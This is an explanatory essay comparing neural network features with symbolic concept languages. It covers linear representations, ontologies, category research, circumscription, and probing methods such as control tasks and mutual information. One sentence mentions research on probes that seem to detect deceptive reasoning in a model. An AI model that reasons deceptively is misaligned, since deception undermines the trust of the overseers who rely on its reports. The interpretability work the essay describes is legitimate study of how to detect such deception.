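# Do Neural Networks Represent More Than Symbolic Concepts Can Express?

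## What are learned features and symbolic concepts, and what would make either adequate?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many numbers set by training on examples, not by a programmer. The network turns each input, such as a sentence or a picture, into further long lists of numbers, which contain everything it represents about that input. Symbolic artificial intelligence, the older approach, uses named concepts such as "newspaper" or "employee" and explicit rules for combining them. *Symbols and Neurons*, a 2026 review by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, traces the contrast back to programs like MYCIN, an early medical expert system that could show users which rules had led to a diagnosis. Such programs were easy to follow, but they broke down in messy conditions and were hard to scale up. Neural networks handle raw images and text far better, but people struggle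 to follow how they work.

The learned numbers may encode distinctions that no fixed vocabulary has a term for. They may also lack things that a vocabulary with rules provides automatically.

### How a sentence becomes vectors

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting list of numbers for each. The word "paper" gets the same starting list in every sentence. Layers of computation then revise the list, and each layer's output for one word or one input is called an activation vector. In large models, this vector typically has thousands of entries.

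In a transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude, each layer makes two additions to the vector at every position in the text. An attention step brings in information from the vectors at other positions. A second step, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms each position's vector on its own. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, write the update (leaving out some rescaling) as

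$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ stands for the vectors after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ for the vectors partway through that layer, after attention and before the MLP. Since every layer adds to what was already there, the last vector equals the starting vector plus all the contributions made along the way.

Attention is how context gets in. In "the paper sacked its editor", it can carry information about "sacked" and "editor" to the position of "paper", so that the vector there comes to differ from the one in "he folded the paper". (There is a wrinkle. Most chat models attend only to earlier positions, so their vector at "paper" cannot reflect a verb that comes after it. In those models the difference shows up a few words later.)

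Image networks also work in layers, which are usually described as representing simple features first and more complex ones later. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, gives the example of a network that classifies animals. On this account, its first layers represent colours and textures, and later layers represent eyes, ears and fur, then whole animals. He also reports some evidence for this account. When researchers trained simple classifiers on the activations of image networks, those for colours and shapes did well in early layers, while those for more complex concepts did better in later ones.

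### Features as directions

Researchers call the things they find in activation vectors features, but they disagree about what the word covers. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several current uses, including a single neuron (one entry of the vector), a direction in activation space, and a node in a diagram of the network's computation. Roughly, these uses all treat a feature as a property of the input that the network encodes in its activations. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires a feature's activity to predict the presence of some concept and to have a causal effect on behaviour connected with that concept.

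Single neurons turned out to be poor candidates, because many respond to several unrelated things. The favoured alternative is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that concepts correspond to directions. It helps to think of an activation vector as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the vector has entries. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes such a point as lying more or less far along thousands of directions at once, many of them matching some property of the input that is useful for prediction. In symbols,

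$$h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,\phi_i$$

where $\phi_i$ is the direction for feature $i$ and $\alpha_i(x)$ is the amount of that feature in input $x$. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, illustrate the sum with a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal to the Wimbledon title. Its vector should be a sum of parts for tennis, for each of the two players, for a championship match, for an event in England, for a decisive win, and so on. There are many more possible concepts than dimensions, so the directions have to overlap (the superposition hypothesis), and the scheme can only work if a given text needs few of them.

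The best-known evidence, recounted in *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025), is that the vector for "men" minus the vector for "women" is close to "king" minus "queen", as if one fixed step changed the gender and left everything else the same. Later support includes experiments in which adding a single direction to a model's activations changed its behaviour predictably.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that "concepts are directions" covers several separate claims. One concerns constant offsets, such as the one between king and queen. Another is that a weighted sum of the vector's entries recovers the property. A third concerns decomposing the vector into a sum, and a fourth concerns subspaces of several dimensions. Even in two dimensions, the direction one adds to strengthen a concept can differ from the direction one uses to measure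 it. Suppose a network stores an amount $a$ of "about newspapers" along $(1, 0)$ and an amount $b$ of "about money" along $(1, 1)$, which gives the vector $(a+b,\ b)$. Adding $(1, 0)$ increases $a$, but measuring $a$ requires the weights $(1, -1)$, since $(a+b) - b = a$. The weights $(1, 0)$ would return $a+b$, which includes the amount of "about money".

Some properties cannot be represented by a single direction. Days of the week and months of the year form circles in the activations of some language models, and a circle needs two dimensions. Barez and colleagues review the evidence on both sides and treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, which seems about right.

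### A small ontology

The symbolic counterpart of learned features is a concept language. The most common kind is an ontology, which lists the types of things that exist in a domain and the relations that can hold between them. Davis (1993) describes choosing a representation as answering the question "In what terms should I think about the world?", and an ontology is an explicit answer to that question.

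Here is an invented one for the newspaper business. It has four classes: Person, Organisation, Document, and Newspaper, with every Newspaper counting as a Document. It has three relations: an Organisation *publishes* a Document, an Organisation *employs* a Person, and a Person *edits* a Document. New concepts come from definitions built out of these parts:

$$\text{NewspaperCompany} \equiv \text{Organisation} \sqcap \exists\,\text{publishes}.\text{Newspaper}$$

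An ontology can define a newspaper company as an organisation that publishes at least one newspaper. If someone enters the facts that Herald Ltd is an Organisation and that it publishes the *Morning Herald*, which is a Newspaper, a reasoning program can derive that Herald Ltd is a NewspaperCompany and print the steps. The same definition works for any company added later. But the ontology cannot record that the *Morning Herald* has become rather sour in tone unless someone adds a term for that.

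### One word, three representations

The word "paper" illustrates the difference. The table gives three sentences in three forms. The sense numbers refer to a shortened dictionary-style list: (1) material in thin sheets, (2) a printed copy of a newspaper, (3) the company that publishes a newspaper, (4) a scholarly article. The vectors are invented, and real ones would be about a thousand times longer.

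| Sentence | Single symbol | Dictionary sense | Invented vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| He folded the paper | PAPER | 1 or 2 | (0.9, 0.2, 0.1) |
| The paper sacked its editor | PAPER | 3 | (0.1, 0.8, 0.6) |
| The paper was rejected | PAPER | 4 | (0.3, 0.1, 0.9) |

The single symbol doesn't distinguish between the sentences. The list of senses separates them, but it requires choosing one sense for the folding sentence, where the man may be holding a blank sheet or this morning's newspaper.

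The vectors represent these distinctions by degree. Suppose the direction $\phi = (-0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0)$ stands for "acts as an organisation". Multiplying each sentence's vector by $\phi$ entry by entry and adding up gives −0.38 for the folding sentence, 0.58 for the sacking and −0.10 for the rejection, so a cut-off at zero selects only the company. Now suppose the first sentence continues "after reading the front page" and its vector moves to (0.8, 0.4, 0.2). Its score rises to −0.16. A copy of a newspaper is then closer to the company than an unspecified sheet is, although nobody has defined a sense for that intermediate position.

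These hand-picked numbers illustrate what this form of representation can express, but they are not evidence about real networks. The ontology states in a single line that the company publishes the thing the man folded, while the three vectors do not include this relation.

### What "adequate" means

The terms for judging whether any of these forms is good enough come from early symbolic AI. McCarthy and Hayes (1969) wanted a program that would decide what to do by reasoning in a formal language. *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes three kinds of adequacy for judging candidate languages.

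A representation is metaphysically adequate if the world could have that form without contradicting the facts of interest. A description of the world as particles and the forces between them meets this standard. A representation is epistemologically adequate for a person or machine that can use it in practice to express the facts they actually have. The particle description does not meet this standard, since nobody can use it to say that John is at home or that dogs chase cats. McCarthy and Hayes more tentatively propose heuristic adequacy, which requires that the language can also express the reasoning that solves a problem.

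*Properties for Knowledge Representation Systems*, a later page of course notes, turned this into a checklist of four properties: representational adequacy ("the ability to represent the required knowledge"), inferential adequacy (deriving new knowledge from old), inferential efficiency (steering that process in productive directions) and acquisitional efficiency (picking up new knowledge automatically where possible). According to the notes, no single system does best on all four. Broadly, ontologies are strong at deriving new knowledge by explicit steps, and networks are strong at acquiring it.

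Representational adequacy measures how well a form of representation holds the distinctions that a task or domain requires, so it is undefined until the task or domain is specified. The bare symbol PAPER is adequate for a spelling checker, but a translator into a language with separate words for the material and the article needs at least the list of senses. Colour words follow the same pattern. Räz describes work by Zaslavsky and colleagues, who compared how speakers of different languages divide up one standard chart of colours. The languages differ in how many terms they use, and the researchers explain the divisions as efficient compromises between precision and economy, whose balance depends on what each society needs to communicate.

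McCarthy and Hayes also noticed a limit that applies beyond formal languages. They wrote that ordinary language is adequate for the facts people tell each other in it, but cannot express what people know about how to recognise a particular face.

### Four tests for a distinction

The face example suggests that "does the network represent this?" is too broad a question. It is better to ask separately whether a distinction is present in the network, whether it can be read out, whether the network uses it, and whether it can be named.

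A distinction is present in the activations if someone with unlimited skill and computing power could recover it from them. This standard is easy to meet, since even the raw pixels of a photograph contain enough information to tell a cat from a dog.

A distinction is readable if a simple decoder can extract it, usually a probe, which is a small model trained to predict a property from activation vectors. Irony, for example, can be present without being readable. Suppose that one entry of a vector, $a$, is 1 when the speaker's words are kind and 0 when they are harsh, and that another entry, $b$, is 1 when the speaker's real attitude is kind and 0 when it is harsh. A remark is ironic when the two entries differ, so the vector fully determines whether it is ironic. Yet no linear decoder can extract this. Such a decoder computes $w_1a + w_2b + c$ and answers "ironic" when the result is positive.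 The result would have to be positive at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and adding those two conditions gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2c > 0$. It would also have to be negative at (0, 0) and (1, 1), which gives the contradictory condition $w_1 + w_2 + 2c < 0$. A decoder that can also multiply the two entries gets every case right, so whether irony is readable here depends on which decoders count as simple. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) draws a related distinction within the linear representation hypothesis, between features that a layer represents linearly and features that a linear readout can recover, and proves a gap between what linear and non-linear decoders can achieve.

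A network uses a distinction if changing that distinction changes what the network does. In the invented vectors for "paper", the third entry separates the rejected article (0.9) from the folded sheet (0.1), and any probe could learn to read it. But if the rest of the network takes in only the score along $\phi$, which gives the third entry a weight of zero, editing that entry cannot change the output. Barez and colleagues raise this point for a much more serious case, in which a probe appears to detect deceptive reasoning in a model and researchers still need targeted interventions, meaning edits to the activations during a run, to find out whether it is a false alarm.

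Finally, a distinction is nameable if people can state it in words. Symbolic systems are designed so that the distinctions they use are also nameable. Brachman and Levesque (2005) quote Brian Smith's hypothesis that outside observers would naturally read the internal structures of an intelligent machine as statements of what it knows, and that these structures would also help cause its behaviour. Nothing in the training of a neural network ensures that its internal structures meet both conditions. Barez and colleagues therefore define a concept as a distinct and reusable unit of information, whether or not it has a natural description in human terms, and they note that research has so far concentrated on concepts that people readily understand.

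This matters to anyone who uses named concepts to inspect AI systems, as more people will have to now that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent. Räz gives the example of network dissection, which compares the image regions that a neuron responds to most strongly with a fixed list of labelled concepts. The method cannot detect a concept missing from the list, and it may label a neuron "airplane" when the neuron responds to shiny tubes with horizontal bars.

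## What do symbolic concept languages leave out?

Network dissection misses any concept that is not on its list, and even a longer list would be finite. There is a general argument that any fixed vocabulary must omit detail. In a symbolic concept language, each thing either falls under a concept or does not. But things belong to human categories by degrees, the boundaries between categories shift with context, and useful rules have more exceptions than anyone can write down. A vector can change slightly to reflect each of these differences. According to this argument, learned representations therefore keep distinctions that symbolic ones discard.

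The claims about categories have decent evidence behind them. The step from there to the conclusion is weaker than it looks.

### Membership by degrees

In *Word Meanings*, Anderson and Nagy (1989) call the view under attack the standard model. On this model, a word's meaning is a set of necessary and sufficient conditions for applying it. The ability to fly can't be part of the meaning of "bird", since some birds don't fly and plenty of other things do. The invented definition of a newspaper company works the same way. An organisation either meets the conditions or doesn't, and all those that meet them are equally newspaper companies.

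The psychologist Eleanor Rosch collected the best-known evidence against this picture. In *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories* (1975), she gave 209 students lists of 50 to 60 members of each of ten categories, including fruit, birds, furniture and weapons. The students rated how well each member fitted their idea of the category, from 1 (best) to 7. Her instructions gave the example that a retriever is a very "doggy" dog and a Pekinese less so. The students agreed closely. When she split them into random halves, the halves' average ratings correlated at 0.97 or higher, and for nine of the ten categories 95% of the students gave the top-rated item a 1. In earlier work she had found that such ratings also predict how quickly people can verify that an item belongs to a category.

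These results show that some members are better examples than others, which isn't the same as belonging to a greater degree. A 7 on Rosch's scale could mean a very poor example or something outside the category. The difference matters because subjects in Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983) rated 3 as a better example of an odd number than 447, although "odd number" has an exact definition that everybody knows.

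Yes-or-no questions are a better test of membership. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked 30 Princeton undergraduates whether items belonged to particular categories, then asked them again in a later session. On intermediate items, such as whether bookends are furniture, the students disagreed with each other and often with their own earlier answers. *Finding Fuzziness in Neural Network Models of Language Processing* (2021) gives the tomato as another borderline case from this work, and concludes that vagueness involves individual uncertainty as well as a lack of consensus. If people are following a definition of "fruit", that definition doesn't determine whether a tomato is one.

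Still, a vocabulary of yes-or-no attributes can express degrees. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, asked people to list the attributes of category members and found that the most typical members share the most attributes with the others. If a robin has nine of the ten attributes that people commonly list for birds and a penguin has five, counting them gives a graded scale. Psychologists dispute how far such similarity explains categories. *Similarity-Based Categorization and Fuzziness of Natural Categories* describes a rival view that people sort things by something closer to a rule or a theory.

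### Cups that become bowls

In *The Boundaries of Words and Their Meanings* (1973), the linguist William Labov tested whether the boundaries of word meanings are fixed. He showed people line drawings of cup-like containers and asked them to name each one. In one series, the containers kept the same depth and grew wider, until the widest was two and a half times as wide as it was deep. He also asked people to imagine the container in different settings: with somebody drinking coffee from it, full of mashed potatoes on a dinner table, or holding flowers.

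People agreed on what to call the ordinary cup shape but disagreed about the intermediate ones. They also switched from "cup" to "bowl" at a narrower width when the container held food than when the same drawings had no setting.

Labov then wrote down a definition of "cup" that fits this behaviour, which Université Sorbonne Nouvelle's *Sémantique distributionnelle*, a course handout, reproduces. Write the ratio of width to depth as $1 + r$, so that $r = 0$ for a container exactly as wide as it is deep. Up to some threshold $r_b$, people always say "cup". Between $r_b$ and a higher limit $r_t$, they say it with probability

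$$P(\text{cup}) = \frac{r_t - r}{r_t - r_b}.$$

The threshold $r_b$ is the sum of positive amounts for whichever of eight features the container has, such as a single handle, a saucer, or use for hot liquid food. As a made-up example, suppose a container is twice as wide as it is deep, so $r = 1$, and $r_t = 1.4$. If it holds coffee and $r_b = 0.6$, the probability of "cup" is 0.4/0.8, or one half. If it holds mashed potatoes instead, it loses the features for hot liquids. If this lowers $r_b$ to 0.2, the probability falls to 0.4/1.2, or one third, although the drawing has not changed.

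This definition is a problem for the argument that people usually base on Labov's cups. It replaces yes-or-no membership with degrees and accounts for context, but it is still symbolic, since it consists of eight named features, a ratio and some constants.

It is also unclear whether context changes a word's sense or only what the word refers to. In an experiment that Anderson and Nagy recount, Anderson and Ortony (1975) gave people sentences to remember. The word "doctor" was the better cue for recalling "Nurses have to be licensed", and "actress" was better for "Nurses can be beautiful". Anderson and his colleagues concluded that a word has a family of potential meanings and that its sense can vary slightly with each use. Johnson-Laird replied that, apart from truly ambiguous words like "bank", the sense stays fixed and only the thing referred to varies. "He eats the food" is true of countless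 different scenes, but it isn't ambiguous. That seems a fair point about dictionaries, but it helps a fixed vocabulary less, because a system that needs to represent how he is eating still has to record that somewhere, and the word "eat" doesn't specify it.

### The boat that will not cross the river

McCarthy, who with Hayes had proposed the three kinds of adequacy, later described what he called the qualification problem. In *Circumscription* (1980) he considers the rule that people can use a boat to cross a river. For a rowing boat, the rule holds only if the oars and rowlocks are present, unbroken and the right size for each other. The rule also fails if the boat leaks or is chained to a post. Anyone can keep adding conditions, and a rule that contained all of them would be nearly useless, because a program would have to confirm every one before concluding that people can use the boat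 to cross.

The qualification problem is a practical obstacle because nobody has the complete list of exceptions in advance. It doesn't prove that symbolic languages can't express those exceptions, since for any finite collection of situations, some finite list is complete. Training a network doesn't supply the list either, and a network that has never encountered a chained boat may get that case just as wrong. But a network might be able to weigh many considerations together without a rule that names each of them.

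### Coffee in a cup, a can and a tree

In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Paul Smolensky (1988) proposed a theory of human intuition, by which he meant skilled processing such as fluent speech or seeing how to solve a problem. (Connectionism is the study of cognition using neural networks.) The traditional assumption was that intuition runs on unconscious rules, stated in the same concepts that people consciously use. Smolensky's subsymbolic hypothesis instead holds that the state of the intuitive system is a vector of numbers that changes according to numerical equations. A conscious concept corresponds to a complex pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many such patterns. Under this hypothesis, a complete, formal and precise description is generally feasible only at the level of the units, and descriptions in ordinary concepts will be incomplete, informal or approximate.

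Smolensky illustrated this with an example from an opponent, Zenon Pylyshyn, who proposed in a 1984 debate that a network's representation of coffee is its representation of a cup with coffee minus its representation of a cup without coffee. Smolensky imagined the representation of a cup with coffee as a set of active features: a brown liquid with a flat top, a brown liquid with curved sides and bottom, a brown liquid touching porcelain, a hot liquid, an upright container with a handle, and a burnt smell. Subtracting the empty cup removes only the container with the handle. The curved sides and the contact with porcelain remain, so the result represents coffee as it appears in a cup.

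Starting from a can of coffee or a tree with coffee gives other results. A can might leave dry brown grounds packed against metal, and a tree might leave berries on a branch. These patterns share a family resemblance, and Smolensky thought that the overlap could do most of the work that an identical symbol COFFEE does in a symbolic system. In a symbolic system, the context of a symbol consists of the other symbols around it. In a subsymbolic one, the context changes what is inside the symbol. (The subtraction is the same as in "king" minus "queen", but here the result changes from one pair to the next.)

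Smolensky's example is a thought experiment in which every feature is an English phrase, though he acknowledged that real features should be finer. A symbolic system with a predicate for each phrase could draw all the same distinctions. The example therefore shows how a representation could vary with context, and why that might be useful, but it gives no reason to think that words could not describe the variation. Smolensky also said that he was formulating the approach, not arguing for its scientific merits.

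His account treats each connection in a network as a soft constraint, which pushes towards a conclusion but can be overridden by others. A leak can then outweigh every reason to use the boat, without anyone having written an exception into the rule. In a draft commentary, *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism*, McCarthy (1987) called the idea of a subsymbolic level plausible enough to be worth exploring. His *Notes on Proper Treatment of Connectionism (PTC)* (1988) add that connectionism seems to deal with only one kind of brittleness, the kind that partial conclusions relieve, and not with a lack of elaboration tolerance, his term for how easily a description can take in new facts. Someone can tell a rule-based program that the boat now has an outboard motor by adding a sentence, but in 1988 it was much less clear how to give a network that fact.

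### Counting the distinctions

The simplest argument against symbols is based on counting. A list of $k$ yes-or-no concepts can separate at most $2^k$ kinds of case, because two cases with the same answers look identical. Twenty concepts can therefore separate at most 1,048,576. A vector with 4,096 entries, each stored in 16 bits, contains 65,536 bits and can take up to $2^{65{,}536}$ values. By this measure, the vector can distinguish vastly more cases than the list of twenty concepts.

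The comparison is flawed because the limit of $2^k$ applies only to flat lists of attributes, not to languages with relations. If the newspaper ontology had a relation *criticises* between documents, it could define a document that criticises a newspaper, a document that criticises a document that criticises a newspaper, and so on without end.

The other problem is worse for the argument. The stored vector is itself a finite string of symbols. Someone could introduce 65,536 predicates of the form "bit 3 of entry 17 is 1", and the resulting concept language would separate every pair of vectors that the network can separate. (Exact real numbers would be different, since there are more of them than there are finite strings. Computers don't store exact real numbers.)

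Smolensky anticipated this objection, since researchers often simulate networks on digital computers. He replied that the symbols in such a simulation stand for the activations of units and the strengths of connections, not for coffee or cups. His reply is right, but it implies that symbols can express anything a stored vector can. People still dispute how much one can express with symbols that stand for things people have concepts of, and how long the descriptions must be.

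A symbolic language can sometimes express a concept only at great length. Suppose a container counts as a cup if it has at least 11 of 21 features. A network can count the features present and check whether the total exceeds 10.5. If rules can only take the form "if it has this feature and this one and this one, it is a cup", a separate rule is needed for each way of choosing 11 features from 21, which makes 352,716 rules. If the language also includes the phrase "at least 11 of", one rule is enough.

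Logic can also have the advantage over weighted sums. One short logical formula expresses the earlier toy version of irony, but no weighted sum can compute it.

The defensible claim is that, given a particular vocabulary, some distinctions that matter for a task take far more symbols to state than anyone could write, check or learn. A different vocabulary would make different distinctions impractically long to state. The evidence about fruit, cups and boats does not support the stronger claim that symbols cannot express these distinctions in principle.

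### Repairs and their prices

Researchers on the symbolic side knew about these difficulties and proposed remedies for each. Fuzzy logic, which grew out of Zadeh's *Fuzzy Sets* (1965), lets membership take any value from 0 to 1, so a tomato can be a fruit to degree 0.5. In the usual version, "not" subtracts the value from 1 and "and" takes the smaller of two values.

Somebody has to choose the degree to which a tomato is a fruit, and the rules for combining degrees have odd consequences. If the tomato is a fruit to degree 0.5, it is also "not a fruit" to degree 0.5. Fuzzy logic commonly scores "and" by taking the smaller value, so the tomato is "a fruit and not a fruit" to degree 0.5, though most people would expect a contradiction to score zero. Osherson and Smith (1981) pointed out that a striped apple is a better example of a striped apple than of an apple. Taking the smaller value can't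 produce that result, because the score for "striped apple" can never be higher than the score for "apple".

Probabilistic logics keep the concepts sharp and soften the rules. In *Markov Logic Networks* (2006), Richardson and Domingos attach a weight $w_i$ to each formula and give a possible situation $x$ the probability

$$P(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_i w_i\, n_i(x)\Big)$$

where $n_i(x)$ counts the instances in which formula $i$ holds, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. A situation in which a boat fails to carry anyone across becomes unlikely instead of impossible. With a weight of 2, each such failure makes a situation about 7.4 times less probable, other things being equal. This goes a long way towards solving the problem of exceptions. But the weights have to come from data or from somebody's judgement, and $Z$ is a sum over every possible situation, of which there are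 $2^k$ if there are $k$ yes-or-no facts. Practical systems therefore usually approximate it. They also end up looking rather like Smolensky's soft constraints, and he noted himself that certain networks perform statistical inference.

McCarthy's own remedy for the qualification problem was to let a program assume that nothing is wrong unless it has reason to think otherwise:

$$\text{Boat}(x) \land \neg\,\text{Abnormal}(x) \rightarrow \text{CanCross}(x)$$

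Circumscription, the method he proposed, assumes that as few things are abnormal as the known facts allow. An exception can then be added with a new sentence, such as one saying that leaky boats are abnormal, without changing the original rule. But assuming as few abnormalities as possible can lead to the wrong conclusion. Hanks and McDermott (1987) described a case in which someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a person. The program should conclude that the person dies, but it can equally well conclude that the gun somehow became unloaded during the wait, because each story contains one exception to the rule that things stay as they were.

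McCarthy proposed handling shifting boundaries by treating contexts as objects that a program can reason about. *Notes on Formalizing Context* (1993) uses the formula $\text{ist}(c, p)$ to mean that $p$ is true in context $c$. One of Labov's containers can then be a cup in the context of drinking coffee and a bowl in the context of dinner, without contradiction. Further rules carry facts from one context to another. This captures the shift if someone has identified the contexts and written the rules, but a program would still need something like Labov's numbers to determine the width at which the name changes.

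One simple fix is to add finer predicates, such as CoffeeInCup and CoffeeInCan. This requires no new logic, and a parent class Coffee can hold whatever is true of all of them. But a thousand kinds of thing in a thousand settings would need up to a million predicates, and people would have to agree on how to apply each one.

That matters because knowledge expressed in language has the advantages Smolensky lists: many people have access to it, different people can check the same conclusion, and beginners can use it with little experience of the subject. A vocabulary of four classes has all these advantages, while the 65,536 bit predicates have none of them, although they leave out nothing that the network stores. Most of the repairs fall in between, and they tend to recover detail by adding numbers or terms that are harder for people to supply and check. Many researchers now combine networks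 with symbolic components. Stan and colleagues reviewed 273 studies of symbolic explanation in deep learning, and 123 of them built such hybrids.

### "That shade"

Philosophers have had a version of this dispute about human perception. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans doubted that people have as many colour concepts as shades they can tell apart. Someone looking at paint samples can distinguish dozens of reds but may have words for only four or five. If Evans is right, the content of the person's experience is finer than the concepts they bring to it. Many philosophers took this as a reason to think perception has nonconceptual content, which is content a person can have without the concepts needed to describe it.

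John McDowell replied in *Mind and World* (1994) that this overlooks concepts expressed by pointing. A person looking at a sample can think "that shade", and the phrase picks out the colour exactly as finely as they see it. McDowell counted this as a real concept only if the person could still think of the shade, and recognise it again, for at least a short time after the experience.

Kelly (2001) challenged this requirement in *Demonstrative Concepts and Experience*, arguing that people can see a difference between two shades side by side and yet be unable to say, once the samples are gone, which of the two a new sample matches. They experience those shades but, by McDowell's own test, lack concepts of them. Others objected that McDowell has the order of explanation backwards, since a person can form the concept "that shade" only because they already see the shade in all its detail. Defenders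 of McDowell can weaken the memory requirement, but then it is hard to say what having the concept adds to seeing the colour.

McDowell's reply works best as a point about expression. It shows that a language with only a few colour words can still pick out any shade as long as the sample is there to point to, but someone who hears "that shade" over the telephone learns nothing about the colour.

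## When does decoding a detail show that a network represents it?

Learned representations may hold distinctions that a practical vocabulary leaves out, but nobody can see them by looking at the raw activations. Researchers usually start by training a probe to decode them. A probe's success is weak evidence on its own, because some decoder can recover almost any detail of the input from the activations. Editing the activations and watching how the network's behaviour changes gives better evidence, though edits can also mislead.

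### Training a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model distinguishes the noun "love" from the verb. They run the model on many sentences and save the activation vector $h$ that one layer produces at each word. People label each word with its part of speech. The researcher then trains a linear classifier on the labelled vectors from most of the sentences, leaving the model unchanged. The classifier learns a list of weights $w_k$ and a constant $b_k$ for each part of speech $k$, and predicts the one with the highest score $w_k \cdot h + b_k$. The researcher measures its accuracy on the remaining sentences.

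A probe's accuracy is informative only when compared with a baseline. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained linear probes on BERT, an early transformer language model. Their probe for 12 broad parts of speech scored 92.3%, while always guessing the most common label would score 31.8%. Their probe for names of people, places and the like scored 93.5%, but always guessing the most common label would score 86.1% on that task.

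The labels can also leave it unclear which concept a probe has detected. A probe learns whatever separates the labelled examples, and Räz argues that a set of examples never fully determines which concept it illustrates. In an extreme case from *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe told two tasks apart with 100% accuracy in all 32 layers of the model Chameleon-7B. The two tasks used different words, so the probe only had to detect the vocabulary.

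*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) sets a stricter standard for saying that a model encodes which of two things causes the other. A probe must answer correctly and reverse its answer when a minimal edit to the text swaps cause and effect, and a random direction in the same activations must do no better than chance. Even so, the models' yes-or-no replies often did not match the answer that the probe could read from their activations.

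### Random labels

A flexible enough probe can learn the task itself, using the activations only to look up which word it is dealing with. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the 45 part-of-speech tags. "Love" might count as an adverb in every sentence, and "the" as a plural noun. A probe can only get these labels right by identifying the word and remembering its label. They called the difference between the two scores selectivity:

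$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

On the first layer of ELMo, another early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe improved by only 0.1 points on the real task but by 21.6 on the random one, so much more of its success could come from memorising. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points.

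Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and a word's identity is often enough to guess its part of speech.

That explanation points to a weakness in the method. The random labels depend on word identity, which the activations do encode, so a high control score may come from the activations rather than the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports this problem with its own probe, which scored 74.48% on random labels. Selectivity would have ranked that probe the worst of those compared, but another of the paper's tests suggested the opposite.

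More recent work designs the control to rule out a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether an activation vector from a model's written-out reasoning will help when copied into another run. Vectors from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among vectors from the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

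### A vector cannot add information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to the whole idea of separating what the probe learns from what the representation contains. They treat probing as an attempt to measure mutual information. Let $X$ be the sentence, $R$ the vector and $T$ the part of speech of a word. Then

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

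where $H(T)$ is the average number of bits needed to state the part of speech, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the number still needed by someone who has seen the vector. If "love" is a noun in half of a set of sentences and a verb in the other half, $H(T)$ is 1 bit. Reading the sentence settles the matter, so $I(T;X)$ is also 1 bit.

The network computes $R$ from $X$ and nothing else, and processing can lose information about $T$ but can't create any. This is the data-processing inequality:

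$$I(T;R) \le I(T;X)$$

If BERT never produces the same vectors for two different sentences, someone could in principle recover each sentence from its vectors, so the vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the text does. A perfect probe would then measure a fact about English, and the result would be the same for any network that gives different sentences different vectors.

Real probes are far from perfect, as measurements by Pimentel and colleagues show. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every context. Their probes extracted more information about parts of speech from BERT in only five of eleven languages. In several others, they extracted slightly less from BERT. The theory rules this out for a perfect probe, but these probes had too little data to find all the information. For grammatical relations between words, which depend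 more on context, BERT's biggest advantage was about 12%, in English.

The inequality doesn't account for how hard the information is to extract. In the toy example of irony, no linear decoder could tell when the entries $a$ (kind words) and $b$ (kind attitude) differed. Suppose the next layer adds a third entry containing the product $ab$. This adds no information, since $ab$ can be computed from $a$ and $b$. But a linear decoder can now detect irony, because the sum $a + b - 2ab$ is 1 for ironic remarks and 0 for sincere ones. A network may do a lot of useful work by making existing information easier to extract.

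Some researchers therefore measured how easily a detail can be extracted. *Conditional Probing and Usable Information* defends probing on the view that a system knows whatever it makes easier to predict. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) counts the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the vectors, including the bits needed to describe the probe. A probe that has to memorise its answers takes many bits to describe, so memorising raises the count.

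### Recovering the whole prompt

Pimentel and colleagues assumed that different sentences get different vectors. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved it for the usual kind of transformer language model, under mild conditions. Take two different prompts $s$ and $s'$, and measure how far apart their final vectors are for network weights $\theta$:

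$$D(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2$$

The operations in a transformer are smooth in a strong sense, so $D$ is either zero for every choice of weights or zero only on a set of weights that a random draw has probability 0 of hitting. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing one choice of weights that gives the two prompts different vectors. Since training starts from random weights, the two vectors differ at the start with probability 1. They also prove that no finite number of ordinary training steps can move the weights into that set.

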